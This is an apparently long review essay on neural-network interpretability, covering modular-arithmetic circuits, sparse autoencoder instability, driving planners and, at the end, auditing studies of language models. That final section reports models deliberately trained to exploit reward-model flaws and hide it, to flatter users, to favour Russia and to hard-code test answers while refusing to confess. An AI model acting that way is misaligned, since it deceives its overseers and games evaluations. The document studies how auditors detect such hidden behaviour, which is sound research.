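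They compare the clock and pizza to two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently. The comparison is reasonable, but a description this general will cover networks that behave differently when somebody changes them. To predict which sums will fail if one circle is damaged, an engineer still needs to know whether the network is a clock or a pizza.

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) question whether even that difference exists. They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one supposedly using the clock method and the other the pizza method. They examined the sums that all the first-layer units with one frequency compute before the ReLU. In both networks, the sums for all possible inputs formed the same flat disc, the shape the pizza method would produce.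 Hundreds of newly trained networks of both designs gave almost the same result. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

This is hard to reconcile with the different output scores that Zhong and colleagues measured. But both teams' measurements could be right, because one team relied mostly on the outputs and their gradients and the other on groups of hidden units. If so, networks can share the first steps of a method and still differ in what they do with the result.

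The architecture affects which solution a network learns. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues fed in the two numbers' vectors side by side, without adding or mixing them first, the disc became a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. McCracken and colleagues found that simple networks with one hidden layer and fixed inputs use about half as many frequencies as the clock has hours. Adding another layer, or letting the network learn how to represent the numbers, reduces this to a handful, but they don't know why.

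*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement "a robust empirical regularity" and cites Zhong and colleagues among the studies that support it. This overstates their evidence, since most of their networks failed the strict test. Still, it is often possible to predict roughly how a network will do clock arithmetic from its architecture and training settings, but not from the mere fact that it gets every sum right.

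### Tangled pictures and orbits without gravity

The two networks that draw the same skull show even more clearly that different computations can produce the same result. From such examples, Kumar and colleagues propose that ordinary training tends to leave a network's knowledge "fractured" and "entangled". Knowledge is fractured when the network handles one idea in several disconnected pieces, for example by drawing the two sides of a symmetrical face separately. It is entangled when things that should be separate affect each other, so that changing the mouth also moves the eyes.

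*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* disputes the belief that a network's internal representations get better as it gets larger. Its example, a network trained to produce one picture of a skull, proves that a network can give a perfect output while its internal representations are disorderly. The example is much weaker evidence about large networks, which learn from millions of pictures and can't devote their weights to just one.

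In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues looked for a similar problem in physics. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' positions very accurately. Then they trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. Newton's law gives this force from the masses and the distance, but the network's forces did not follow the law. The formulas that described them best were strange and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

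Predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing the forces behind it. Kepler described the planets' ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The network probably learned rules that give nearly the same positions as Newton's law on familiar orbits but are little use elsewhere. The test is indirect, though, because it measures what the network easily learns next, not how it predicts an orbit.

### The case for convergence

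Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the optimistic case in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they get larger and learn more tasks. One reason they give is that fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for one. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to reach the best of these, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

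Huh and colleagues compare two networks by listing the pictures each one treats as most similar to a given picture, then counting how many appear on both lists. Among 78 image models, those that could solve more tasks were more similar to each other. Better language models, which saw only captions, also matched image models more closely. But the highest match between language and image models was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each list has ten pictures, that is fewer than two in common. Random lists would share almost none, so the similarity is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether it is large.

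Similar representations would not imply the same computation. Two toy cars can have the same inputs, the light and the car ahead, while one brakes for the light and the other brakes for the car. Any comparison of those inputs would give a perfect match. Networks can also compute the same function with very different internal responses, as Theiss and colleagues' networks do.

Networks might also converge on a shortcut. For example, training favoured copying the previous action in every imitator that could see it. The argument from many tasks is therefore strongest for large general models and weaker for a network that only learns to drive, unless the driving is varied enough to act like many tasks.

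### Broader data, closed loops and scale

Broader data do remove some shortcuts. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five planners on more varied driving than nuScenes offers, including a blind network of the type that Zhai and colleagues built. This time the blind network had the largest open-loop error of the five and was also the worst in closed-loop driving, with a success rate of 1%. On varied roads, a planner can't get a low loss without information about its surroundings.

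Closed-loop training can expose faults that more recordings of the same kind would not reveal. Suppose the toy car's light comes on whenever the car brakes at all. Two models with zero loss on the recordings then fail within minutes of driving. With weights (0, 1), the car never starts braking, so it hits the car ahead the first time that car stops. With weights (0.7, 0.3), it brakes at 0.7, the light comes on, and the output rises to 1. When the car ahead drives off, the output falls to 0.3, which is enough to keep the light on, so the car never releases the brake.

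Real networks trained to imitate drivers have a similar fault, in that they often fail to move off again after stopping at a traffic light. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) reduced each scene to 128 variables and kept only the two whose past values helped to predict the car's speed. In simulation, failures caused by staying stopped fell by more than 75% compared with earlier systems, and collisions by more than 30%. However, the method can identify true causes only if it has data on everything that matters. A dashboard light that comes on at the first touch of the brake would also help to predict the speed, so the method might keep it too.

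De Haan and colleagues used closed-loop results more directly. They trained one network to act with any subset of its input variables hidden, then tried different subsets to find the one that earned the most reward. In Pong, 30 variables give more than a billion subsets, so they avoided trying them all by assuming that each variable adds to the reward separately. The method kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the number that showed the previous action.

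Closed-loop training doesn't stop a network from learning shortcuts that always work in the simulator. If every simulated car that slows down also shows its brake lights, a network can drive equally well by relying on the lights or on the shrinking gap. The self-play drivers that rely on others to give way learned to do so in a closed loop.

Results from the two image classifiers are mixed on whether scale makes trained copies behave more alike. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of the standard test images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. For BiT, the larger-scale model, the figures were 6% and 25%. Some of this improvement is expected, because more accurate networks have fewer chances to disagree and the BiT copies all started from the same weights. On images with altered contrast, the BiT copies varied more than the ResNet-50 copies. Scale alone had not made the choice of solution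 irrelevant in these models, but both are at least six years old, and copies of larger modern models may agree more closely.

A more direct way to narrow the choice is to add a loss on the activations themselves. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked while they played Atari games and drove in a simulator. They then trained networks to minimise

Loss(actions) + λ · ‖activation map − gaze map‖²

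The second term penalises activity in parts of the image that the person ignored. The network doesn't need gaze data once it is trained. On Bench2Drive, the method's improvement over ordinary cloning was 76% larger than the next best method's, using only 71 minutes of recorded driving. The team acknowledges that people sometimes look at things that don't matter, so the gaze map is only a rough guide to causes. But the gaze data could not have helped this much if the actions had already determined what the network attends to.

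### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers could settle this question for driving by repeating the experiment with fifty classifiers on driving networks. They would train fifty copies at each of several sizes, on narrow and broad collections of roads, some by cloning and some in a closed loop, and keep those with equally good closed-loop scores. Then they would test these copies in scenes that separate cues which normally occur together, such as a car that slows down with broken brake lights, or one whose brake lights are on although it isn't slowing. They could conclude that good behaviour determines which function a network learns if disagreement between the copies fell towards zero as the training roads became more varied, but not if equally good networks still reacted differently.

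Even if the copies agreed completely, they might compute their answers in different ways. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still disagree when somebody intervenes, so this part of the experiment has to change something inside the networks. Researchers could fit a linear map from one network's activations to another's, using data from ordinary driving. They would then suppress whatever the first network uses to represent the gap to the car ahead, and use the map to make the matching change in the second. If both cars changed their plans in the same way, and did so for many other changes not used to fit the map, the two networks would share that part of the computation.

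Trying this first on the disputed clock and pizza networks would take little compute. The researchers would have to decide in advance what kinds of map to allow and how close the match must be, because a flexible enough map can make almost any two networks look the same.

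## Are explanations found after training correct and unique?

An explanation of how a trained network works could be wrong, or it could be one of many that pass the same tests. Researchers can't check an explanation of a large network against the truth, because nobody knows how the network actually works. They have therefore tried their methods on systems that people already understand, and on networks so small that a computer can list every candidate explanation. They have also changed things that should not affect an explanation, such as the random numbers a method starts from, to see whether the explanation changes.

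### A chip that people already understand

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I computer. Electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, sends numbers from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit, and puts the result back. Other engineers had photographed the chip and mapped 3,510 of its transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it starting up three video games and record or change anything inside it.

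Jonas and Kording jammed the transistors in the "on" position one at a time and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Jamming made no difference for 1,565 transistors, while 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two games and 186 for only one. Those 186 carry out simple operations, such as adding, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because only Donkey Kong failed without it. They also doubt that the pattern would hold for other games.

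Other methods also gave results that looked like discoveries. Some transistors switched at a rate that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though none of the five examples shown had any direct connection with it. A statistical test of which regions influence which others correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its running result, but for one of the games it missed the influence in the other direction. When Jonas and Kording reduced all the activity to six patterns, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing. Those signals are real, but knowing about them does little to explain how the chip adds two numbers.

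The transistor experiment is the most worrying for interpretability because it is a proper intervention. It correctly shows that a part matters in the situations tested, but still suggests the wrong role for it. However, a video game is an awkward test because it uses most of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors would have been far more informative if they could have controlled exactly which code was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known that chips contain them. People who study neural networks can often control what the network is computing and search for a specific mechanism. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed only did addition, and they could test it on every possible sum.

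### Hidden features that researchers planted

Another way to know the right answer is to build it into the data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations. Each was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 directions from a hidden set of 3,200. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder to recover the hidden directions, and gave each one the number of hidden directions and the number to use at a time.

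When some directions were much more common than others, as features are in real language models, all four types reconstructed the activations fairly well, capturing about 71% of the variation. But three of the four found only 7% to 9% of the hidden directions, nearly all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which uses a fixed number of features for every input, found 43%. When all the directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a close relative, found only three of the 3,200, although most people would consider its reconstruction score reasonable.

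Many different lists of features can rebuild the activations well while using only a few features at a time, so a good score doesn't mean that the autoencoder has found the right list. Behavioural losses have the same problem.

How far this carries over to real networks is uncertain. Packing 3,200 directions into 100 numbers makes recovery difficult, and earlier tests were easier, many with only about twice as many directions as numbers. In one artificial test, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, recovered the planted features almost perfectly, as long as the sparsity penalty was neither too strong nor too weak. Nobody knows which of these artificial setups a language model resembles, or whether its activations are sums of separate directions at all.

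### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

An explanation that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted the competing explanations for very small networks. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They tested the two usual strategies for explaining a network.

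One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The team listed all possible circuits, ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and kept those that still got XOR right every time. They then looked for ways to read every unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They chose a cut-off for each unit, counted activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and checked that the gates always agreed with the network. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

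The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then locate it. The team wrote XOR as a formula with intermediate results, such as "at least one input is 1", and searched for groups of units that might hold each result. The test is an intervention:

1. Run the network on one input and save the activations of the chosen units.
2. Run it on a different input, but put the saved activations in place of the new ones.
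3. Swap the matching intermediate result in the formula in the same way.
4. Check that the network and the formula give the same answer, and repeat for every pair of inputs.

The team accepted only perfect agreement. They tried just two formulas on this network and found 159 placements in total, some for each formula.

An example from another XOR network of the same size shows how readings can multiply. Méloux and colleagues list 24 valid readings for one of its circuits. Two units in its second hidden layer, here called P and Q, behave like this:

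| Inputs | Activation of P | Activation of Q | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Middling | Middling | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | Low | High | 1 |
| Both 1 | High | Low | 0 |

Someone who counts "middling" as high reads P as "the inputs are equal" and Q as "the inputs are not both 1", so the output is the opposite of P. Someone who counts "middling" as low reads P as "both inputs are 1" and Q as XOR, so the output is a copy of Q. Both readings fit all the data, but they differ on which unit already holds the answer.

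An intervention could distinguish between these two readings. If a researcher raises P and leaves Q alone, the output should change under the first reading and stay the same under the second, so the result would rule out at least one of them. The circuit-first search doesn't include this test because it uses only activations that real inputs produce. Two others of its 24 readings differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of values that never occurs.

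So the figure of 45,500 exaggerates the disagreement, and many of the 85 circuits probably overlap as well. The algorithm-first search is harder to dismiss because it includes interventions. For the network with units P and Q, the team tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain length, and the interventions ruled out all but four. That still doesn't give a unique explanation, and the team could also place the remaining formulas in more than one part of the network.

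As the team widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one explanation under the circuit-first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the algorithm-first strategy. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. This gives some hope that large networks will have fewer explanations, since they are trained on many tasks. But when the team trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

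### Different features from different random starts

Researchers can run the same explanation method twice on a language model and compare the results, though they can't list every possible explanation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Each feature in an autoencoder has two directions, one for detecting the feature and one for rebuilding the activations. They paired off the features of the two autoencoders as well as possible, once using each direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

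For Pythia 160M, a small language model, only 42% of about 33,000 autoencoder features were shared between training runs, compared with 30% of about 131,000 for the larger Llama 3 8B. Even with nine autoencoders for the small model, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features made sense to a reader, so training a single autoencoder is likely to miss meaningful features that another run would have found.

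The size of the effect depends a lot on the settings. Autoencoders with more features agreed less, those trained for longer agreed more, and an older type that uses ReLU units was more stable than TopK. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one setting, the share of closely matching features was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already nearly as good after 5 million tokens, so someone who tracked only reconstruction quality would have stopped training far too early.

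Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and measured how often each feature reappeared. About half the features turned up in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the team compared only the rebuilding directions and used a shorter list of features. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to rare surface patterns, such as fragments of words.

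Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions differ. For example, suppose a network stores the hour as a point on a circle, like a clock face. One autoencoder might describe the circle with directions pointing at 12, 4 and 8, and another with directions pointing at 2, 6 and 10. Either set can rebuild every hour. But the nearest directions are 60° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so under the matching rule the two autoencoders would have no features in common, even though both had found the circle. In such a case, researchers should explain the circle rather than ask which three directions are the true features. The team adds that not every unstable feature need arise this way.

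More training doesn't remove the instability completely. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. They built more stable autoencoders by collecting features from many runs, keeping those that reappeared most often and training briefly again, with almost no loss in reconstruction. ReLU autoencoders have hardly any unstable features even without this procedure, but they captured only about 83% of the variation, compared with 89% for TopK.

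Another proposed fix, the "archetypal" autoencoder, builds its features out of typical activations. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, gave each run its own random start and found that archetypal runs ended up about twice as far apart as ordinary ones, at 0.35 against 0.17 on a scale where 0 means identical. The method's inventors had reported close agreement between separate runs, but those runs all started with identical features, so they agreed perfectly before training began.

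Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field should prioritise consistency between runs, and report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features for TopK autoencoders. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 42%, which are shares of features above a threshold. Song and colleagues also found TopK more consistent than the older type, whereas Paulo and Belrose found it less consistent. According to Brzozowski and Chung, who don't take a side, Paulo and Belrose have suggested that part of the discrepancy may come from how many features in each autoencoder never become active.

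### Convincing features in untrained networks

Researchers can also test an explanation method on a network that has learned nothing, as Adebayo and colleagues did with heat maps in 2018. If a heat map looks much the same after researchers replace the trained weights with random numbers, it can't be showing what the network learned, however sensible it looks.

Heap and colleagues did the same for sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the activations of language models of several sizes, using both trained models and versions with randomised weights. They then had a language model describe each feature, and scored each description by how well a language model could use it to judge which highlighted words activate the feature. In a model with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The scores fell to nearly chance only in a control where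 every word was replaced by fresh random numbers each time it appeared. In the smallest models, the trained versions scored higher than the randomised ones.

The descriptions of the random network's features may well be correct. Even with random weights, a network responds in a similar way each time it reads the word "lion", so an autoencoder can find a lion feature there and a language model can describe it accurately. But that description isn't evidence of something the network learned. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one word or very few in every layer, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. They conclude that the scores are inadequate, and explicitly do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

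Running the method several times can reveal problems that don't show up in the scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no features reappeared consistently across runs, though the descriptions could still score highly. This check is useful because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. However, it requires several training runs instead of one, and a feature that reappears every time could still have the wrong description.

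Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37° of its random starting point. This constrained autoencoder scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a normal one, and its features worked equally well for editing facts in the language model. A feature can still learn a good deal within 37°, so this is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it may seem. With completely fixed directions, the autoencoder captured only 58% of the variation, compared with 85% for a normal one, and was clearly worse at editing. The result does show that the usual scores are too easy to achieve, and Korznikov and colleagues claim no more than that.

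### Whether there has to be only one explanation

Having several explanations is not always a problem. The toy car with weights 0.7 and 0.3 braked "because the car ahead braked and the dashboard light was on", and also "because 0.7 and 0.3 add up to 1". Both explanations are true, at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, which use different basic quantities but make identical predictions, and use whichever is more convenient. These examples don't fully answer the XOR result, though, because the team deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. "The answer is in P" and "the answer is in Q" can't both be right in the way the two explanations of the toy car are.

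A better reply is that researchers can rule out many rival explanations with more interventions. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, that an explanation must account for all the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. Choosing the simplest explanation would not be enough, because several in their experiments were equally simple. Having one extra unit is also a poor reason to reject an explanation that is completely different from the others.

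Interventions can mislead as well. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that changing activations by hand may switch on pathways that are normally dormant. The output then changes as predicted, but the explanation misrepresents how the network usually works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that an explanation found this way still lets people predict and control the network. Both are right, because they have different goals. An engineer can use a dormant pathway to make a car brake harder, but that pathway doesn't explain why the car braked on an earlier drive.

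Paulo and Belrose take a similarly practical view of features. They recommend treating a list of features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. Barez and colleagues likewise treat an autoencoder's features as one of several valid ways to divide up the activations. On this view, nobody can go through a finished list of features and certify that nothing dangerous is missing, since another run would have produced a different list.

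### How much evidence is enough

People who disagree about interpretability often accept different kinds of evidence. Jonas and Kording want to understand the brain as engineers understand a chip, by dividing it into modules and knowing how each module's outputs depend on its inputs. One test they mention is whether someone could replace a module with an artificial one. The account of clock arithmetic does well on this test, because Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 units with formulas and the network worked as before. Rudin is stricter, and would not trust a separate explanation of a high-stakes decision when people could use a model they can read directly. Engineers who judge a car by how it drives would presumably care about an explanation only if they learned something from it about the driving that they could check.

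Barez and colleagues ask for causal evidence that a proposed mechanism is necessary, sufficient and specific. If a driving network brakes because of a feature for brake lights, then suppressing the feature should stop the braking, activating it on an empty road should cause braking, and neither change should affect lane keeping. An explanation that passes all three tests is much better supported than one that rests only on a plausible label for a feature. However, the Donkey Kong transistors would pass the necessity test, and they would also appear specific if researchers tested only three games.

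Most published explanations also haven't been compared with a serious alternative. A researcher typically proposes one account, tests its predictions and reports that they came true. Either reading of P and Q would have passed that kind of test. The evidence would be more convincing if the researcher also wrote down at least one other account that fits the same data, found an intervention for which the two accounts predict different results, and carried it out. For the braking network, the alternative might be that the feature responds to any red light near the middle of the image. A video with a red shop sign at the end of a straight road would distinguish the two accounts, because only the alternative predicts that the feature will respond. A video of a car with broken brake lights wouldn't, because both accounts predict that the feature will stay inactive.

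## Have explanations of trained networks been of use?

Even a correct explanation of a network can be useless, while a rough one can still help, as the Concept-Wrapper Network's display did in the robotaxi. One way to judge an explanation's usefulness is by whether it let someone predict a failure, repair one or learn something when the network's behaviour or a simpler method could not have.

The comparison with simpler methods matters because people can easily be impressed by a discovery they could have made with less work. Reading the toy car's weights reveals that it brakes for the dashboard light, but removing the bulb and driving the toy car behind one that brakes reveals the same thing. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that looking inside networks has taught anyone much about how networks behave. Recent evidence supports them on some points but not on others.

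### A rear camera and a traffic-light score

Three 2026 studies trained sparse autoencoders, or close variants, on driving networks. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) used two planners, iPad and GTRS, which predict a score for each of many possible paths. They placed the autoencoder just before the scoring component, where each path has its own activations.

Motzkus and Bernhard removed iPad's inputs one at a time and found that taking away the rear camera left the features unchanged. There was also no measurable gradient from the planner's output back to that camera, so small changes in its picture would not affect the choice of path. Engineers can use this finding, because a planner that ignores the rear camera can't detect a fast car approaching from behind. Either the camera is a waste of money or the training needs to change. But these checks didn't require an autoencoder,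 since anyone can remove an input or check a gradient in any network. The team that blanked out the cameras of the planner VAD in 2023 ran much the same test.

Their finding about traffic lights depended more on the autoencoder. GTRS predicts a separate score for each thing that the NAVSIM benchmark measures, such as progress, collisions and obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard took a group of features that are active when there is a car ahead, set each one to its average value and recorded how much each predicted score changed. All the scores changed, including the one for traffic lights. A car close in front often means a junction or a queue at a red light, so the planner had apparently learned to use the car as a sign of these.

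An engineer could confirm this by editing the car out of a picture of a junction and checking whether the traffic-light score changes. But a street scene contains thousands of things to edit, and the feature helps the engineer choose which to try first. The finding's practical value is less clear, because GTRS already scored 0.9987 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights with the autoencoder in place, so there were almost no violations that the shortcut could explain.

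### Switching off three features

Motzkus and Bernhard also tried to repair GTRS. One feature, number 177, had a negative influence on several of the predicted scores, and two others, 59 and 71, were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero in every scene and tested the planner on NAVSIM again:

| Measure (0 to 1) | All features on | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
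| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The new overall score is also better than the 0.524 that GTRS gets without an autoencoder. But the planner now makes about a sixth less progress, and much of the improvement may come from caution. NAVSIM multiplies the rest of the score by terms such as staying on the drivable area, so a planner that often leaves the road can gain a lot by driving more cautiously. GTRS predicts progress separately, so an engineer could also try giving it less weight in the choice of path, without looking inside the network.

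Motzkus and Bernhard don't report what happens when they switch off three features chosen at random. There are more than 2.7 million ways to choose three features out of 256, and some would probably raise the score by luck. They also don't report whether they chose the features on one set of scenes and tested the result on another, which would guard against such luck.

An autoencoder changes the driving even when no features are switched off, because it reconstructs the activations imperfectly. One with 1,024 features scored 0.552, 0.028 better than the original planner, while an archetypal autoencoder cut the score to 0.151. A small improvement is therefore possible without explaining anything. Motzkus and Bernhard also chose the three features for their effects on the scores, not for what they represent. The repair may well be real, but it is weak evidence that anyone understood the fault.

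### Features that repeat the planner's inputs

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a small driving planner that uses one camera, and trained autoencoders on the activations from which it proposes and scores paths. Without using labels, they sorted the autoencoders' features into four groups that tend to be active together. One group was most active when the car was stopped or moving slowly straight ahead, one when it was going straight at speed, one in left turns and one in right turns. In 98.3% of scenes, the most active group matched the intended route (straight, left or right).

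This is less impressive than it sounds, because the intended route is one of the planner's inputs. The route and the car's past motion go directly into the activations that the autoencoder encodes. The result is a reasonable check of the method, since it shows that the autoencoder kept this information in an orderly form, but the route could already be read from the input.

Gagvani and colleagues learned more by mixing inputs from different scenes. They ran the planner on 9,000 images, combining each with three routes and two driving histories, and measured how much each input contributed to the variation in the planner's features. The route accounted for 26.1% and the history for 24.0%. The image accounted for 14.3% directly and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The features therefore depend on the camera, which could not be assumed because planners without camera input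 do so well on some tests. The same analysis of the planner's chosen paths would show more directly how much the camera affects the driving.

The team then tested whether what a feature responds to predicts what it does. They edited images to turn a green light red, or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and noted which features changed. Then they turned up each of those features by hand and measured the braking. If a feature that rises at a red light stands for a reason to stop, turning it up should make the car brake harder. Braking changed in the predicted direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response explained only about 3% of the variation in the effect.

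Finally, Gagvani and colleagues trained a small additional network that takes the features as input and corrects the planner's scores for its own paths. This reduced the average error of the chosen path by 3.44%. Using the raw activations instead gave 80% of that improvement, and using an encoder trained from random weights for this one task reduced the error by 2.86%. The planner's average error is 1.40 m, so the autoencoder's advantage over raw activations is about a centimetre. All of these tests were open-loop, so they don't show whether that difference would matter on a road. The features helped slightly, but only as inputs to another network, and using them this way didn't require knowing what any of them meant.

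### Edits that avoid simulated crashes

In November 2026 a third team tried to prevent particular crashes. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict both how a scene will develop and how the car should move. Their features are blocks of up to four directions, so a block can vary in more than strength. They named each block by comparing where in the image it was active with the positions of cars, roads and traffic lights.

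The team collected 16 cases in which one of two models planned a path into another vehicle. In one case, the car was heading for a box truck. The team took the block that best matched the positions of cars and added a direction from that block to the activations. The car then arrived about half a second later and missed the truck. In another case, they removed a block associated with roads, and the car slowed down and left more room for a UPS truck. Both edited plans also passed checks, such as staying on the road and driving comfortably, in all three runs with different random noise.

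The first edit was about ten times as large as the original activations, and the second about two and a half times as large. The team had also found the first direction by calculating, for a different scene, which change would slow the car without moving it sideways. We would therefore expect the edit to slow the car, and the fact that it did doesn't show that the model had misjudged the truck. Three random directions within the same block all failed to prevent the crash, so a large disturbance wasn't enough by itself. For the UPS truck, though, one of three random alternatives also worked.

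The results for all 16 cases are more mixed. Tao and colleagues searched through many blocks, directions, strengths and combinations, and selected edits by whether they avoided the collision and how well the car then drove. Eleven of the 16 edits avoided an at-fault collision in all three runs, but only six also passed every driving check in all three. The repeat runs used the same scenes as the search, so they don't show whether an edit that prevents a collision in one scene would help or do harm in another. Each test also covered only one four-second plan, with the other vehicles following their recorded paths.

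An ordinary collision check, like the one Waymo runs on every proposed path, might have rejected these plans without an explanation of the model. An explanation could add why the model makes them, and the team suggests that the model may sometimes overestimate how much room it has. In 122 other scenes, the road block tended to be more active when the lane was clearer of vehicles. The rank correlation was 0.64, or 0.45 after adjusting for differences between recordings and for how much of the image the lanes, roads and vehicles filled. The hypothesis is useful because it predicts that, in new scenes, the model will plan more crashes where this block is too active for the space available.

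### Looking for planted faults

Researchers who want to compare ways of finding faults in language models usually plant a fault, because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real model. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score responses during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated it without knowing what to look for. The hidden objective was found by the three teams that had the model's weights and training data, but not by the fourth, which could only converse with the model.

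This is only weak evidence for looking inside the network, because the successful teams had two advantages at once and only one team lacked them. Marks and colleagues also found that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to using an autoencoder, and such a search requires access to the data but not to the network's internals.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them run the game more than 11,000 times. They trained copies of the open language model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used four combinations of training methods for each behaviour, which made 56 models. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described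 it. They then trained all the models not to confess, some more thoroughly than others.

The agent could chat with the model in every condition, and in most conditions the agent also had one extra tool. At the end of each run the agent made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
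| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many varied inputs, runs the target model on them and gives the agent the results. Without a helper, the same three tools were no better than chatting, so their success depended heavily on good engineering. The internal tools had also been through several rounds of tuning, but most of them read the activations for a fixed set of 50 general prompts, whereas the agent could have the helper test a specific suspicion. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the tools were built rather than from whether they examine the model's activations or its outputs.

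The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and less thoroughly trained against confessing, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the models more thoroughly trained against confessing. Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on those.

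Autoencoders did best on a model trained to be sceptical of laws that regulate AI. The agent found this bias in one run out of 16 by chatting, and in eight with an autoencoder. The autoencoder pointed it to features for AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until it noticed the bias. However, with each of two tools that use a helper model, the agent found the bias in 15 runs out of 16.

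A good clue did not always lead the agent to the hidden behaviour. Another model cheated at programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was close to the truth, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between the tool and the agent. A more capable agent might make better use of such clues.

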